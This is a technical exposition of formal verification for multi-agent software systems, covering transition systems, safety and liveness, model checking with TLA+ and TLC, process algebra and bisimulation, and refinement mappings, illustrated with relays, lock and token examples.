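# Formal Verification of Multi-Agent Software Systems: Proving External Behaviour and the Limits of Abstract Models

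## What is claimed when a system of agents is verified

Formal verification of a multi-agent software system is an attempt to prove mathematically that the system can never behave in a way its specification forbids. An *agent* is a software component that chooses its own actions based on what it has received and stored. A multi-agent system contains several agents that act at the same time and exchange messages, in pursuit of shared or conflicting goals. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) uses a small marketplace as an example. A seller asks a mediator to advertise an item at a price, and the mediator tells the other agents. An interested buyer with enough money notifies the mediator, which takes down the advertisement and transfers the item to the buyer and the money to the seller. The seller may withdraw the advertisement until a buyer shows interest.

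Even in a protocol this small, the seller's withdrawal and the buyer's purchase may both be on their way to the mediator, and either may arrive first. Someone who tries the marketplace a few times on one computer may see only one of these orders. Verification has to cover both, along with every other order in which the agents could act.

### One transition system for the agents and their environment

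Reasoning about every possible order of events at once requires a mathematical object that contains them all. This is usually a *transition system*, a set of states with labelled steps between them. A state of the marketplace records everything at one instant, including what each agent has stored, which messages are in transit and who owns which item. A step changes the state through a single action, such as sending an offer. The *environment*, which includes the users, the network, the hardware and anything else outside the agents that can affect them, also takes steps. The model includes runs in which the network loses a message only if someone has written message loss into it as a possible step.

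No agent ever sees this global state. Leslie Lamport, whose modelling language is discussed below, concedes on a Microsoft Research page that some people find it hard to believe that a distributed system has one. He says that over forty years of experience have taught him that using one is the most generally useful approach.

Agents run simultaneously, but most such models let one agent step at a time and represent concurrency by allowing every possible order of steps, which is called *interleaving*. Two tasks of *l* steps each can be interleaved in (2*l*)!/(*l*!·*l*!) ways, or 184,756 when each has ten steps. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) applies this formula to agents pursuing two goals in parallel. The simplification is harmless as long as each step in the model is small enough that nothing could interfere halfway through it. If the mediator's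 code first checks that an item is still for sale and then transfers it, while the model does both in one step, the model omits runs in which another agent acts between the check and the transfer.

The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents has *m* states, the system can have up to *m*ⁿ, because any state of one agent can occur together with any state of the others. Ten agents with ten states each give up to 10¹⁰ combinations, not counting messages in transit, though some combinations may be unreachable. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) call this growth *state explosion* in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, and put the limit of plain enumeration at around a million states. Compact representations of sets of states have allowed some checks to exceed 10¹²⁰ states, mostly where the system has a regular structure to exploit.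 In the worst case, the difficulty is probably unavoidable. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of verification for agents built on language models, that the time to check one agent's model grows polynomially with its size, whereas checking several composed agents is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. Nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

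### What the specification is about

An observer outside the marketplace can see an advertisement appear and can take part in a purchase, so these are *external actions*. The mediator's search through its own list of items is an *internal action*. Whether the mediator keeps a list or a database doesn't matter to a customer, so a claim about external behaviour should hold either way. For this reason, the theory has an operation called hiding, which makes chosen steps invisible before any comparison.

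The *specification* states precisely what behaviour counts as correct, such as that the mediator never sells one item to two buyers. The *model* is the transition system, simpler than the code, that is checked against the specification. The *implementation* is the code that runs, together with its libraries, machines and surroundings. Mendez and Kampik write the core of their marketplace in a language that translates both to Scala, where it runs, and to Lean, where a computer can check proofs about it. The Lean proofs do not cover the Java libraries that the Scala version depends on, so even in this system part of the implementation is unverified.

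In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard account of what a specification can require of a single run. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has a property if every run it can produce is in the set.

A *safety* property is a claim that something bad never happens, for example that a baker never serves a customer ahead of one who came earlier. If the baker breaks this rule, the violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

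A *liveness* property says that something good eventually happens. In an example from the newsletter Computer Things, anyone who requests a library book eventually gets a chance to borrow it. Only an endless run without the book violates this property, because after any finite wait the book might still come back. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that some continuation will satisfy, whatever has happened so far. They also prove that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. Leaving out the liveness property is risky, because a system that does nothing satisfies every ordinary safety requirement.

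An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state. For example, at most one of the two directions at a crossroads has a green light. Every invariant is a safety property, but the bakery rule, which is a safety property too, is an invariant only if the state records who arrived when.

A *counterexample* is a run that violates the property. At the crossroads, the north–south light might turn green, and then an ambulance driver's remote control might turn the east–west light green as well. An engineer can read such a run and see what to repair.

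### Searching, proving and testing

A simple controller for that crossroads stores the colour of each light, red or green, and whose turn it is. Both lights start red. A light may change to green only on its turn, but it may change to red at any time. The turn may pass to the other direction only while both lights are red.

*Model checking* explores this automatically. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, records the states it has visited and stops when no new ones appear. Two lights and a turn have eight possible combinations. Only four are reachable, and none of them has two green lights. If one did, the checker would print the path to it as a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking for the counterexamples alone.

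*Deductive proof* establishes an invariant without visiting states, by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The condition "at most one green light" fails the second part. If the east–west light is green during north–south's turn, the condition holds, but the next step could turn the other light green too. The controller can never reach that state, but the condition does not rule it out. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, that a light is green only during its own turn. Every step preserves this, and it implies the original condition. Finding such strengthenings is a large part of the work in real proofs. Liveness needs a different argument, typically based on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever, like the number of readers ahead in the queue for a book. It usually also needs a *fairness* assumption. The crossroads rules allow the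 turn to pass back and forth endlessly with both lights red, so one has to assume that an action which keeps becoming possible eventually occurs.

A proof can cover any number of agents, while a model checker that enumerates states covers one finite instance, say five agents. Proofs have traditionally required more labour. Mendez and Kampik report that it took substantial effort in Lean to prove that changing an item in a list leaves the list's length the same. AI is now reducing this labour. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, describe an automated pipeline at their company, Reasonable, that started from more than 16,000 pairs of a model and a property and produced over 3,000 machine-checked proofs.

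*Testing* executes the implementation itself, with its real libraries and timing, but a passing test covers only the runs that happened. Model checking and proof cover all the runs of a model that stands in for the implementation.

### TLA+ and TLC

Much of the evidence about verification in industry concerns TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems above the level of code. A TLA+ model has variables, an initial condition and a next-step relation. In the terms of *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006), a state assigns values to the variables, a step is a pair of states, and an action is a formula that is true or false of a step. Within an action, a plain variable stands for its value before the step and a primed one for its value after. The rule that lets the north–south light turn green reads

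turn = "ns" ∧ ns = "red" ∧ ns′ = "green" ∧ ew′ = ew ∧ turn′ = turn

where the last two parts say that nothing else changes. Joining all such rules with "or" gives the relation Next, and the whole model is the formula Init ∧ □[Next]ᵥ. The box means "always", and the subscript *v*, which lists the variables, also permits steps in which none of them changes. Fairness conditions go on the end when liveness is at stake. One trap for newcomers is vocabulary: as Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, notes, users of the language usually call their models "specifications".

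TLC, the model checker that engineers most often use with TLA+, enumerates the reachable states of a finite instance. Mészáros and colleagues demonstrate it on computers that must elect a leader by voting. The model has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine. For three computers, TLC confirms that two leaders never coexist. After a change to one rule lets a computer vote twice, TLC returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders. A different fault, a typing error that stops anything from happening, passes the safety check, and only a liveness property exposes it.

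### The two inclusions

Alpern and Schneider's definition makes verification a matter of one set lying inside another. A successful check or proof establishes

behaviours of the model ⊆ behaviours the specification allows.

People who rely on the software want the same statement about the deployed system, and for that they need a second one:

behaviours of the deployed system ⊆ behaviours of the model.

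Together, the two claims establish that every run of the real system is acceptable. The first, that every run of the model is acceptable, does not by itself establish anything about a running program. The second, that the model includes every run the code can produce, must hold without exception, because a single missing run, such as one where a purchase slips in between the mediator's check and its transfer, may be the one that sells an item twice. Extra runs in the model do less harm. A proof that every run is acceptable still applies to the real system, though a counterexample may be a false alarm if the real system never produces that run.

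The two inclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. A computer can check the first from end to end. For the second, Sifakis, in his part of the Turing lecture, asks for *faithful* models, which have a checkable relation to the real system that ensures whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. He judged this fairly easy for hardware and harder for software, and wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to do it for the two together at the level of detail possible for either alone. A TLA+ model is usually a separate document written by hand, and Mészáros and colleagues warn that it and the code can diverge as the code changes. Parts of the second inclusion may be impossible to prove. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) holds that exhaustive verification of an autonomous system together with its real environment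 is impossible, and that any guarantee about the outside world depends on preconditions, which are often hidden in the model where users cannot find them.

Neither inclusion helps if the specification is wrong. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of an app that recognises birds, where there is nothing to prove without a formal definition of a bird. Even when a definition is possible, it is hard to get right. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated planning tasks into a formal language. Of the results, 96.1 per cent were well-formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent were correct in meaning.

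### Why agents are harder than other concurrent programs

Everything so far applies to any concurrent program. Agents make both inclusions harder to establish, first because they choose among plans. Many classical agents follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) design, in which a program holds beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans for reaching them. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of an agent that wants to go home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus in any case, and if one plan fails it tries another. They counted the paths through agents of this type. A small one, with 62 actions spread over 42 plans, has 128 successful paths if the agent fails whenever a plan fails, and about 6.3 × 10¹² if it can fall back on its other plans. These counts are for one agent pursuing its goals in sequence, before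 any interleaving with others. Designers are unlikely to give up the retries to make testing easier, because in a somewhat smaller design where each action fails five per cent of the time, retries cut the chance of overall failure from 30 per cent to 0.64 per cent.

Agents also act on beliefs that may be false. In a scenario from Dennis and colleagues, a rescue robot searches rubble square by square and may record a square as empty when its sensor has missed somebody. "The robot never abandons a person" is therefore a different claim from "the robot never abandons a person it believes to be there". Dennis and colleagues verify the second kind of claim by having the checker feed the agent every combination of perceptions it could receive. This proves a property of the agent's decisions, but it does not cover the sensors, which also affect what happens to the people in the rubble.

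Finally, different parties may have written the agents. Osman (2008), in *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, considers open systems, where agents join and leave freely and owners usually hide their agents' internals for security and privacy. Nobody can therefore build a faithful model of the whole system. Osman proposes checking the shared interaction protocol together with a short list of constraints that each agent discloses, for example that a buyer cannot pay by credit card. This check can run just before an interaction begins, when the participants are known. Its result holds only if the agents keep to the constraints they disclosed.

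## Composing agents and hiding their internal actions

*Process algebra* is a family of small languages for describing each agent separately, with fixed rules that combine the descriptions into one transition system, so engineers don't have to write out the whole system by hand. An engineer describes the agents, composes them in parallel, synchronizes every send with a matching receive, hides the channels between the agents, and compares the result with a specification written in the same language.

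*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (Groote and de Vink, 2026) traces the approach to two 1973 papers in which Robin Milner argued for basing the meaning of programs on actions. Milner developed this idea into CCS (Calculus of Communicating Systems). Tony Hoare presented CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) as a programming language in 1978 and had turned it into a calculus by 1985. In Amsterdam, Jan Bergstra and Jan Willem Klop developed ACP (Algebra of Communicating Processes). mCRL2, whose design began around 2000, adds data types and a large set of automatic tools to ACP's ideas.

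### Running agents in parallel

The notation P —a→ P′ means that the process P can perform the action a and then behaves as P′. In ACP, a·P performs a and then P, P + Q offers a choice between P and Q, and δ is the process that can do nothing. Two rules, here in the style of De Nicola, in *A gentle introduction to Process Algebras*, define the parallel composition P ∥ Q:

- If P —a→ P′, then P ∥ Q —a→ P′ ∥ Q, and likewise for a step of Q.
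- If P —a→ P′ and Q —b→ Q′, and γ(a, b) = c, then P ∥ Q —c→ P′ ∥ Q′.

The first rule is interleaving. In the second, γ is the *communication function*, which gives the resulting action for each pair of actions that can happen together.

These rules permit communication but don't force it, since interleaving still lets an agent send when nobody is receiving. *Encapsulation*, written ∂_H, prevents this by replacing every action whose name is in the set H with δ. Because x + δ = x, a blocked option drops out of a choice. If H contains both the send and the receive, they can happen only together. *Hiding*, written τ_I, renames every action in the set I to τ. Unlike a blocked action, a hidden action still happens and changes the state, but it can't be seen from outside. Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe, who called this operator concealment, judged it "perhaps most crucial" among the operators of CSP.

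The claim to prove about two agents A and B is then

τ_I(∂_H(A ∥ B)) = Spec

Read from the inside out, the expression puts A and B in parallel, forbids the unmatched sends and receives in H, and hides the completed communications in I. The resulting process behaves like Spec.

CCS and CSP handle synchronisation and hiding differently. In CCS, an action a can synchronise only with its partner ā, and the result is immediately the internal action τ, so no third agent can join in. In CSP, all the agents that share an action must perform it together, and the action stays visible until it is explicitly hidden. ACP allowed any pair of actions to communicate, but three-way communication was awkward. In μCRL, the predecessor of mCRL2, three-way communication required dummy actions, and Groote and de Vink recall that for more than three actions the declarations became forbiddingly large. mCRL2 therefore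 has *multi-actions*, such as a|b|c, in which several actions happen at the same instant. The operator Γ_C replaces the combinations specified in C with single actions, and ∇_V allows only the multi-actions listed in V. A typical system has the form ∇_V(Γ_C(p₁ ∥ … ∥ pₙ)).

In all four languages, the basic communication is a handshake, in which the sender waits until the receiver is ready. To represent a mailbox or a network that stores messages, the model needs another process between the two agents.

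### Two relays and a buffer

Suppose agent A repeatedly accepts a value d from outside and sends it to agent B on a channel c. B repeatedly receives a value on c and delivers it. The action in(d) is the arrival of a value and out(d) its delivery. A user of the pair would like to rely on a simple statement: together they are a queue with room for two values. In ACP's notation the agents are

A = Σ_{d:D} in(d)·s(d)·A

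B = Σ_{d:D} r(d)·out(d)·B

where Σ is a choice over all values d in the set D. The send s(d) and the receive r(d) combine into c(d), provided that the value is the same on both sides, so γ(s(d), r(d)) = c(d). The set H contains s and r, and I contains c.

If there is only one possible value, the letter d can go. Let S₁₀ be the state in which A holds an item and B does not, and name the other states in the same way. Applying the two rules and then ∂_H gives four equations:

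S₀₀ = in·S₁₀

S₁₀ = c·S₀₁

S₀₁ = in·S₁₁ + out·S₀₀

S₁₁ = out·S₁₀

In S₁₁ agent A is ready to send, but B is full and cannot receive, so only a delivery is possible. Without ∂_H, A could also send from S₁₀ to nobody, losing the item, and an empty B could receive and deliver an item that A never sent.

Hiding c turns the second equation into S₁₀ = τ·S₀₁. Process algebra has a law a·τ·x = a·x, because nobody outside can detect a silent step that directly follows another action and removes no options. With this law, in·S₁₀ becomes in·S₀₁ and out·S₁₀ becomes out·S₀₁. Three equations are left:

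S₀₀ = in·S₀₁

S₀₁ = in·S₁₁ + out·S₀₀

S₁₁ = out·S₀₁

The specification is a buffer that holds zero, one or two items:

Q₀ = in·Q₁

Q₁ = in·Q₂ + out·Q₀

Q₂ = out·Q₁

These equations are the same apart from the names. Equations in which an action comes before every recursive call have exactly one solution, so the two systems are equal.

Each agent is either empty or holds one of n values, so the pair has (1 + n)² reachable states. The buffer has 1 + n + n² states, one for each possible queue of length zero, one or two. The difference is n because, for each value, hiding merges the state where A holds it and B is empty with the state where B holds it and A is empty. For ten values the reduction is modest, from 121 states to 111, but it grows with the length of the chain. A chain of ten relays with a single possible value has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and after hiding it reduces to an 11-state counter.

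A check with only one possible value can also be misleading. *Parallel processes*, a textbook chapter on mCRL2, describes a switch that either passes on each value it receives or puts it in a one-place store for later retrieval. With one possible value, hiding the link to the store gives the same three-state counter as the two relays. With two possible values, the switch can store the first, accept the second and deliver the second before the first, so it works as a stack, whereas the relays work as a queue.

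### What each comparison can distinguish

The equals sign in the ACP equation can have many meanings, depending on what an observer can notice. The crudest comparison uses only traces. A *weak trace* is the sequence of external actions in a run, with every τ left out. *Trace refinement* requires every weak trace of the implementation to also be a weak trace of the specification.

The specification W = job·done·W describes a worker that accepts a job, reports it done and starts again. An agent that accepts one job and then silently stops has two traces, the empty trace and "job". Both are traces of W, so trace refinement accepts the agent. Groote and de Vink report that work on a Philips retransmission protocol, later part of an infrared remote-control standard, showed in practice that trace-based verification can overlook deadlocks.

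CSP addresses this by also recording refusals. A *failure* is a pair (σ, X) where the system can perform the trace σ and then refuse every action in the set X. The stopped worker has the failure (job, {done}), but W does not, because W always offers "done" after a job. *Stable failures refinement* requires the implementation's traces and failures to be among the specification's, so it rejects the stopped worker.

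*Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, 2019) gives the standard definition of stable failures refinement, which counts a refusal only in a state with no τ-step available. Its example is a cash machine that, after a request, polls the customer's bank over an unreliable connection, possibly for ever. The polling state always has a τ-step, so it contributes no refusals and the machine passes the check. A worker that accepts a job and then loops internally for ever also passes, although the customer would find it hard to tell from one that has stopped. *Failures-divergences refinement* can detect such loops because it also compares divergences, the traces after which an endless run of τ-steps can begin. CSP treats a process that may have diverged as capable of anything, so an implementation that can diverge fails against a specification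 that cannot.

According to Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, part of the manual for the CSP checker FDR, each resulting counterexample is a trace leading to a forbidden action, a forbidden refusal or a divergence.

*Bisimulation* compares what the systems can still do at each step of a run. De Nicola illustrates the difference with three vending machines that take two coins and then serve coffee or tea. The first lets the customer choose after paying, the second selects the drink itself when the second coin drops, and the third does so when the first coin drops. All three have the same traces. Failures separate the first machine from the other two, and bisimulation separates all three. De Nicola notes that some researchers think bisimulation draws too fine a distinction, since no customer could detect whether the drink was selected at the first coin or the second.

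For systems with internal steps, *branching bisimulation* is a symmetric relation R between states. Whenever s R t and s —a→ s′, one of two conditions must hold:

- a is τ, and s′ R t, so the other system may stay where it is;
- t can take zero or more τ-steps to some t′ and then do t′ —a→ t″, with s R t′ and s′ R t″.

Two states are branching bisimilar if some such relation connects them. For the relays, R pairs both S₁₀ and S₀₁ with Q₁. If the buffer in state Q₁ accepts a second item, the relays in state S₁₀ can match this by first passing their item to B and then accepting the new one.

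*Weak bisimulation* is older and less strict. It also allows τ-steps after the matching action, and it drops the requirement s R t′, so the silent steps may pass through states where different choices are open. Suppose an agent accepts an order, and the customer can cancel until the agent silently commits. A second agent can do the same, but it can also accept and commit in a single step. Weak bisimulation equates the two agents, but branching bisimulation distinguishes them because only the second has runs in which cancelling was never possible. Groote and de Vink write that people long believed the two relations agreed on practical systems, until Peterson's algorithm for mutual exclusion turned out to reduce slightly differently under each.

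Four versions of the worker show how the comparisons differ. The last column uses branching bisimulation with the added condition that, for any two related states, either both can diverge or neither can. Weak and branching bisimulation give the same results for these four versions.

| After accepting a job, the worker… | Traces | Stable failures | Failures-divergences | Branching bisimulation | Divergence-preserving branching bisimulation |
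|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works silently, then reports "done" | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| stops | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| loops silently for ever | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| can retry silently any number of times before reporting "done" | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |

A way of comparing agents is most useful to someone building a multi-agent system if replacing one agent with an equivalent one never changes the behaviour of the whole system. Branching bisimulation does not quite meet this requirement. The processes τ·a and a are branching bisimilar, but τ·a + b and a + b are not, because the silent step in τ·a + b can remove the option of doing b. *Actions, behaviour, equivalence and abstraction*, another chapter on mCRL2, gives the usual fix, *rooted* branching bisimulation, in which only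 a silent first step can match a silent first step. The relays meet this condition automatically because their first action is always external.

### A message that can be lost for ever

The table's last row is the usual situation on a network. Suppose the channel between the relays can lose a message, and A sends it again after each loss. The equation for S₁₀ gains an option:

S₁₀ = lost·S₁₀ + c·S₀₁

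After hiding both "lost" and c, this is S₁₀ = τ·S₁₀ + τ·S₀₁. The first τ is a loop that a run can repeat forever without delivering anything. Branching bisimulation still relates S₁₀ to Q₁, since a lost message leaves the system in a state related to the same Q₁. The unreliable relays are therefore equivalent to the perfect buffer under branching bisimulation. In CSP, however, the trace "in" is now a divergence, which the buffer doesn't have, so the system does not refine the buffer in the failures-divergences model.

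ACP makes the step explicit in *Koomen's fair abstraction rule*. If x = i·x + y, and i is one of the hidden actions in I, then

τ·τ_I(x) = τ·τ_I(y)

After hiding, a process that can repeat i or leave through y is the same as one that leaves through y. This rule assumes a strong form of fairness, in which the system eventually leaves the loop if leaving always remains possible.

van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, defends the assumption in one well-known case. The alternating bit protocol delivers a stream of messages over an unreliable channel by means of acknowledgements and resending. Its specification contains no message loss, and in the model of the protocol every failed attempt shows up as part of a τ-cycle. Without a fairness assumption no protocol of this kind could be correct, because a channel might lose everything. Engineers would then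 have no way to check the rest of its logic for mistakes that have nothing to do with permanent loss.

Van Glabbeek regards such cases as exceptions. If the channel can lose every message, the proof of delivery is wrong. This error is easy to make for wireless networks, where a reasonable model lets any link appear or disappear at any moment. Delivery then always remains possible in the model, so assuming fairness lets one prove that every packet arrives, even if no route to the destination exists.

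In another of van Glabbeek's examples, Bob keeps calling Alice, who can always either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Assuming fairness, she eventually answers, but she may have decided never to speak to him again. When leaving a loop depends on another agent's decision, particularly if somebody else wrote that agent, fairness is an assumption about how the agent will choose.

A common defence is that if each attempt has some fixed chance of success, endless failure has probability zero. Van Glabbeek replies that the models omit the probabilities, and that the chance of success might stay positive but shrink quickly. If attempt number k succeeds with probability 1/(k+1)², the probability that every attempt fails is one half. A referee of van Glabbeek's paper objected that such a system should have a different model that includes the possibility of entering a hopeless state.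 Van Glabbeek answers that a system's model should not depend on the environment in which the system will run.

A verifier with a particular network in mind can still use the referee's suggestion and add a step after which the channel loses everything. No delivery is reachable after that step, so branching bisimulation now rejects the relays as well, and fairness no longer hides the problem. One can still prove that the relays deliver if the channel never takes that step. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) describes every liveness result under a fairness assumption as conditional in this way, and warns that if the system does not behave fairly "all bets are off".

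Van Glabbeek prefers to build on weaker assumptions. *Progress* says that a system will not stay idle when it can act without anyone's cooperation. *Justness* applies this idea to each component of a distributed system. The existing algebras do not suit justness, because they equate some systems that differ in a crucial liveness property when justness replaces fairness.

In the meantime an engineer can run the comparison twice, once with ordinary and once with divergence-preserving branching bisimulation. If only the ordinary comparison succeeds, the difference lies in internal loops, and the engineer needs an argument, based on the real network or the real agents, that each loop will not run for ever. In the textbook's switch, for example, a single value can pass back and forth between the switch and its store for ever. The second comparison takes little extra computation, because *An O(m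 log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (2016) obtains it from the ordinary algorithm by adding a special self-loop to every state on a τ-loop.

### How the tools decide, and at what cost

The mCRL2 tools decide branching bisimilarity by *partition refinement*. The algorithm in *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (Jansen, Groote and colleagues, 2019) first collapses every cycle of τ-steps into a single state, which is valid because all states on such a cycle are branching bisimilar. It then groups states into blocks and splits a block whenever some of its states can silently reach a certain action and others cannot.

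For the relays, all four states start in one block. S₀₁ and S₁₁ can deliver, and S₁₀ can after a silent step, but S₀₀ cannot, so S₀₀ gets its own block. Among the other three, S₀₁ can accept another item, and S₁₀ can after a silent step, but S₁₁ cannot, which leaves {S₀₀}, {S₁₀, S₀₁} and {S₁₁}. Nothing separates S₁₀ from S₀₁, and the three blocks are the three states of the buffer.

For a system with n states and m transitions, the algorithm takes time proportional to m log n. A classic algorithm for weak bisimilarity needs n²m log n + mn^2.376. Comparisons based on traces or failures are PSPACE-complete in general, so the relation that draws finer distinctions is much faster to check. Trace and failure comparisons are harder because a specification may be in any of several states after the same external actions, and a refinement checker must track the whole set. The number of such sets can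 be exponential in the size of the specification.

Laveaux and colleagues reduce this work by skipping a set when the search has already paired the same implementation state with a smaller set. They also show that first shrinking the systems with divergence-preserving branching bisimulation doesn't change the verdict of any of the three refinement checks, and often makes checking considerably faster. They found that the correctness theorems for two published algorithms were false. One of these algorithms, for failures-divergences refinement, was flawed even after they corrected for its non-standard definitions. A verdict is reliable only if the checker is correct, and Jansen and colleagues tested their own code by running it on random inputs and comparing its results with those of other algorithms.

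The tools have to generate the states before any comparison. Groote and de Vink recall that the first realistic state space from the μCRL tools, an alternating bit protocol with two data values, had 74 states and took many hours to generate. The current tools generate more than 100,000 states per second, and in 2026 they can handle and reduce state spaces of around 10¹⁰ states. Generating that many at 100,000 per second takes a little over a day. Larger models need symbolic methods, which store whole sets of states as decision diagrams. mCRL2 has used these methods to check properties of real systems by solving sets of well over 10⁵⁰ Boolean equations.

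Proofs by hand were much slower. At the end of the 1980s, researchers took up a challenge to prove correct the most complex sliding window protocol in Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks. Such a protocol lets a sender have several unacknowledged messages in transit at once. After about a month, Groote and his collaborators found that the protocol could enter a livelock. If an acknowledgement was lost at the wrong moment, one side would resend data for ever without receiving confirmation, unless traffic in the opposite direction broke the loop. Because resending alone could not end the loop, a fairness assumption about the channel did not rule it out. Tanenbaum had not known of the fault and argued that it could not matter, since nobody had noticed it in a decade of implementations. Later editions of the book corrected it. The proof that a repaired protocol is branching bisimilar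 to a bounded queue appeared 14 years after the work began.

Part of the delay came because the group had to invent the method of *cones and foci*. A *focus point* is a state where the implementation has finished its pending internal work, and its *cone* is the set of states that lead to it through internal actions alone. In the relays, S₀₁ is a focus point and S₁₀ lies in its cone. The proof has to match external actions only at focus points, but it must also show that the system always moves towards one.

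The original plan was to hide the internal actions and prove the remaining behaviour equal to a specification. Groote and de Vink conclude that this was cumbersome, mainly because it is hard to write a specification that behaves exactly like an implementation. Koomen's rule is important in theory but is hardly ever used in μCRL proofs. Users of mCRL2 now mostly state individual properties in a logic called the modal mu-calculus and let the tools check them. Engineers still use hiding to explore a system's behaviour. They hide most of the actions, reduce the state space by branching bisimulation and inspect the result as a diagram, hiding more actions if it is still too big to read.

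## Proving refinement for any number of agents

The mCRL2 and FDR comparisons work on one system with a fixed number of agents. A verdict for five agents carries over to six only if somebody proves a *cut-off result*, a separate theorem that small instances are enough. Small instances can miss faults. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of proof problems drawn from TLA+ models of real systems, reports a missed fault in a model of MongoDB database transactions. The model let a single transaction read through two routers with different timestamps, so it could see an inconsistent mixture of old and new data. TLC could not find the fault because the model-checking set-up had only one router.

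A deductive proof avoids the problem by leaving the number of agents as a variable *n*.

### A lock that n agents share

Suppose *n* agents share a lock. The model has a variable *free*, which is 1 if the lock is available and 0 if not, and it records for each agent whether that agent holds the lock. At the start *free* is 1 and nobody holds the lock. There are two kinds of step:

- *acquire*: if *free* = 1, an agent becomes a holder and sets *free* to 0;
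- *release*: a holder stops holding the lock and sets *free* to 1.

Let H be the number of holders. The property to prove is H ≤ 1. A condition Inv proves a property P if three statements are true:

Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Inv ⇒ P

Here Inv′ is the same condition after the step. A condition that meets the first two statements is an *inductive invariant*.

Like "at most one green light" at the crossroads, H ≤ 1 is true in every reachable state but is not inductive. The unreachable state with *free* = 1 and H = 1 satisfies it, and from there a second agent can acquire the lock, which makes H = 2.

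The condition *free* + H = 1 excludes that state. At the start the sum is 1 + 0. An acquire needs *free* = 1, so H is 0 beforehand, and the step turns 1 + 0 into 0 + 1. A release needs a holder, so *free* is 0 beforehand, and the step turns 0 + 1 back into 1 + 0. Since *free* is never negative, H is at most 1. This argument doesn't depend on *n*, whereas a model checker would have to search the *n* + 1 reachable states again for every *n*.

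A model checker can still help to find the invariant. On a small instance, it takes one step from every state that satisfies the candidate condition, rather than starting from the initial state. Given H ≤ 1 and two agents, it returns the troublesome state immediately. The engineer then either strengthens the condition to exclude that state or finds that the system can reach it, in which case the design has a bug.

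Leader election needs a less obvious strengthening. The computers that run etcd, a widely deployed data store, elect leaders using a protocol called Raft, which divides time into numbered terms. The property to prove is that no term has two leaders. It isn't inductive, because it permits a state with one leader and a second candidate that has enough votes to become leader too. Cheng and colleagues show a proof, written by an AI system, that adds two facts. Every leader has votes from a *quorum*, a group large enough that any two such groups overlap, and each voter supports at most one candidate per term. Any two leaders in the same term therefore share a voter that supported only one candidate, so they must be the same computer.

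### Refinement mappings

Refinement means that a specification allows every external behaviour of a system, whereas an invariant establishes only one property. Suppose the lock is now a token passed in messages. A server sends the token to an agent, the agent holds it while working and sends it back, and the server receives it. An observer sees only which agents hold the token. We claim that this system refines the simple lock, whose variable *free* is hidden.

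Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, gave the standard account of how to prove such a claim. They split each state into an external part *e* and an internal part. A detailed system S₁ implements a specification S₂ if S₂ allows every external behaviour of S₁. For each run (e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), … of S₁, the proof must therefore supply hidden states y₀, y₁, … such that S₂ allows (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), …

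In general, each yᵢ may depend on the entire run, including its future. The task is much easier if a function *f* can compute the specification's state from the current state of S₁ alone. Such a function is a *refinement mapping* if it meets four obligations:

1. *f* leaves the external part of the state unchanged.
2. *f* takes every initial state of S₁ to an initial state of S₂.
3. Whenever S₁ can step from a reachable state s to t, either S₂ can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
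4. *f* takes every complete run of S₁ to a run that satisfies the liveness conditions of S₂.

All the obligations except liveness concern single states or single steps rather than whole runs, so the prover can work through the actions of S₁ one by one.

For the token, let *f* set *free* to 1 if no agent holds the token and to 0 otherwise. Each step of the token system then has a counterpart:

| Step of the token system | Effect on the simple lock |
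|---|---|
| The server sends the token to an agent | none |
| The agent receives the token | acquire |
| The agent sends the token back | release |
| The server receives the token | none |

This table is correct only if there is exactly one token, counting the server, the agents and the messages in transit. This condition is the inductive invariant, and it again holds for any *n*. If the network could deliver a message twice, the invariant would fail, and two agents could hold the token at once.

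While the token is on its way to an agent, *free* is still 1 under *f*, even though the server has already given the token out. This is allowed because *free* is hidden, so it need not match any variable in the system.

The steps with no effect are called *stuttering* steps, and they correspond to τ steps in process algebra. Abadi and Lamport consider only specifications in which repeating a state, or deleting a repeat, never turns an allowed run into a forbidden one. For the same reason, the TLA+ formula □[Next]ᵥ permits steps that change nothing. For the two relays, *f* would list B's item followed by A's, so the hand-over between them would be a stuttering step.

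If the network can lose the token, the loss is also a stuttering step because it does not change the set of holders. The invariant weakens to "at most one token", which is still enough to prove the first three obligations. A system can therefore meet those obligations even if no agent will ever hold the lock again. The fourth fails only if the specification requires that a free lock is eventually acquired.

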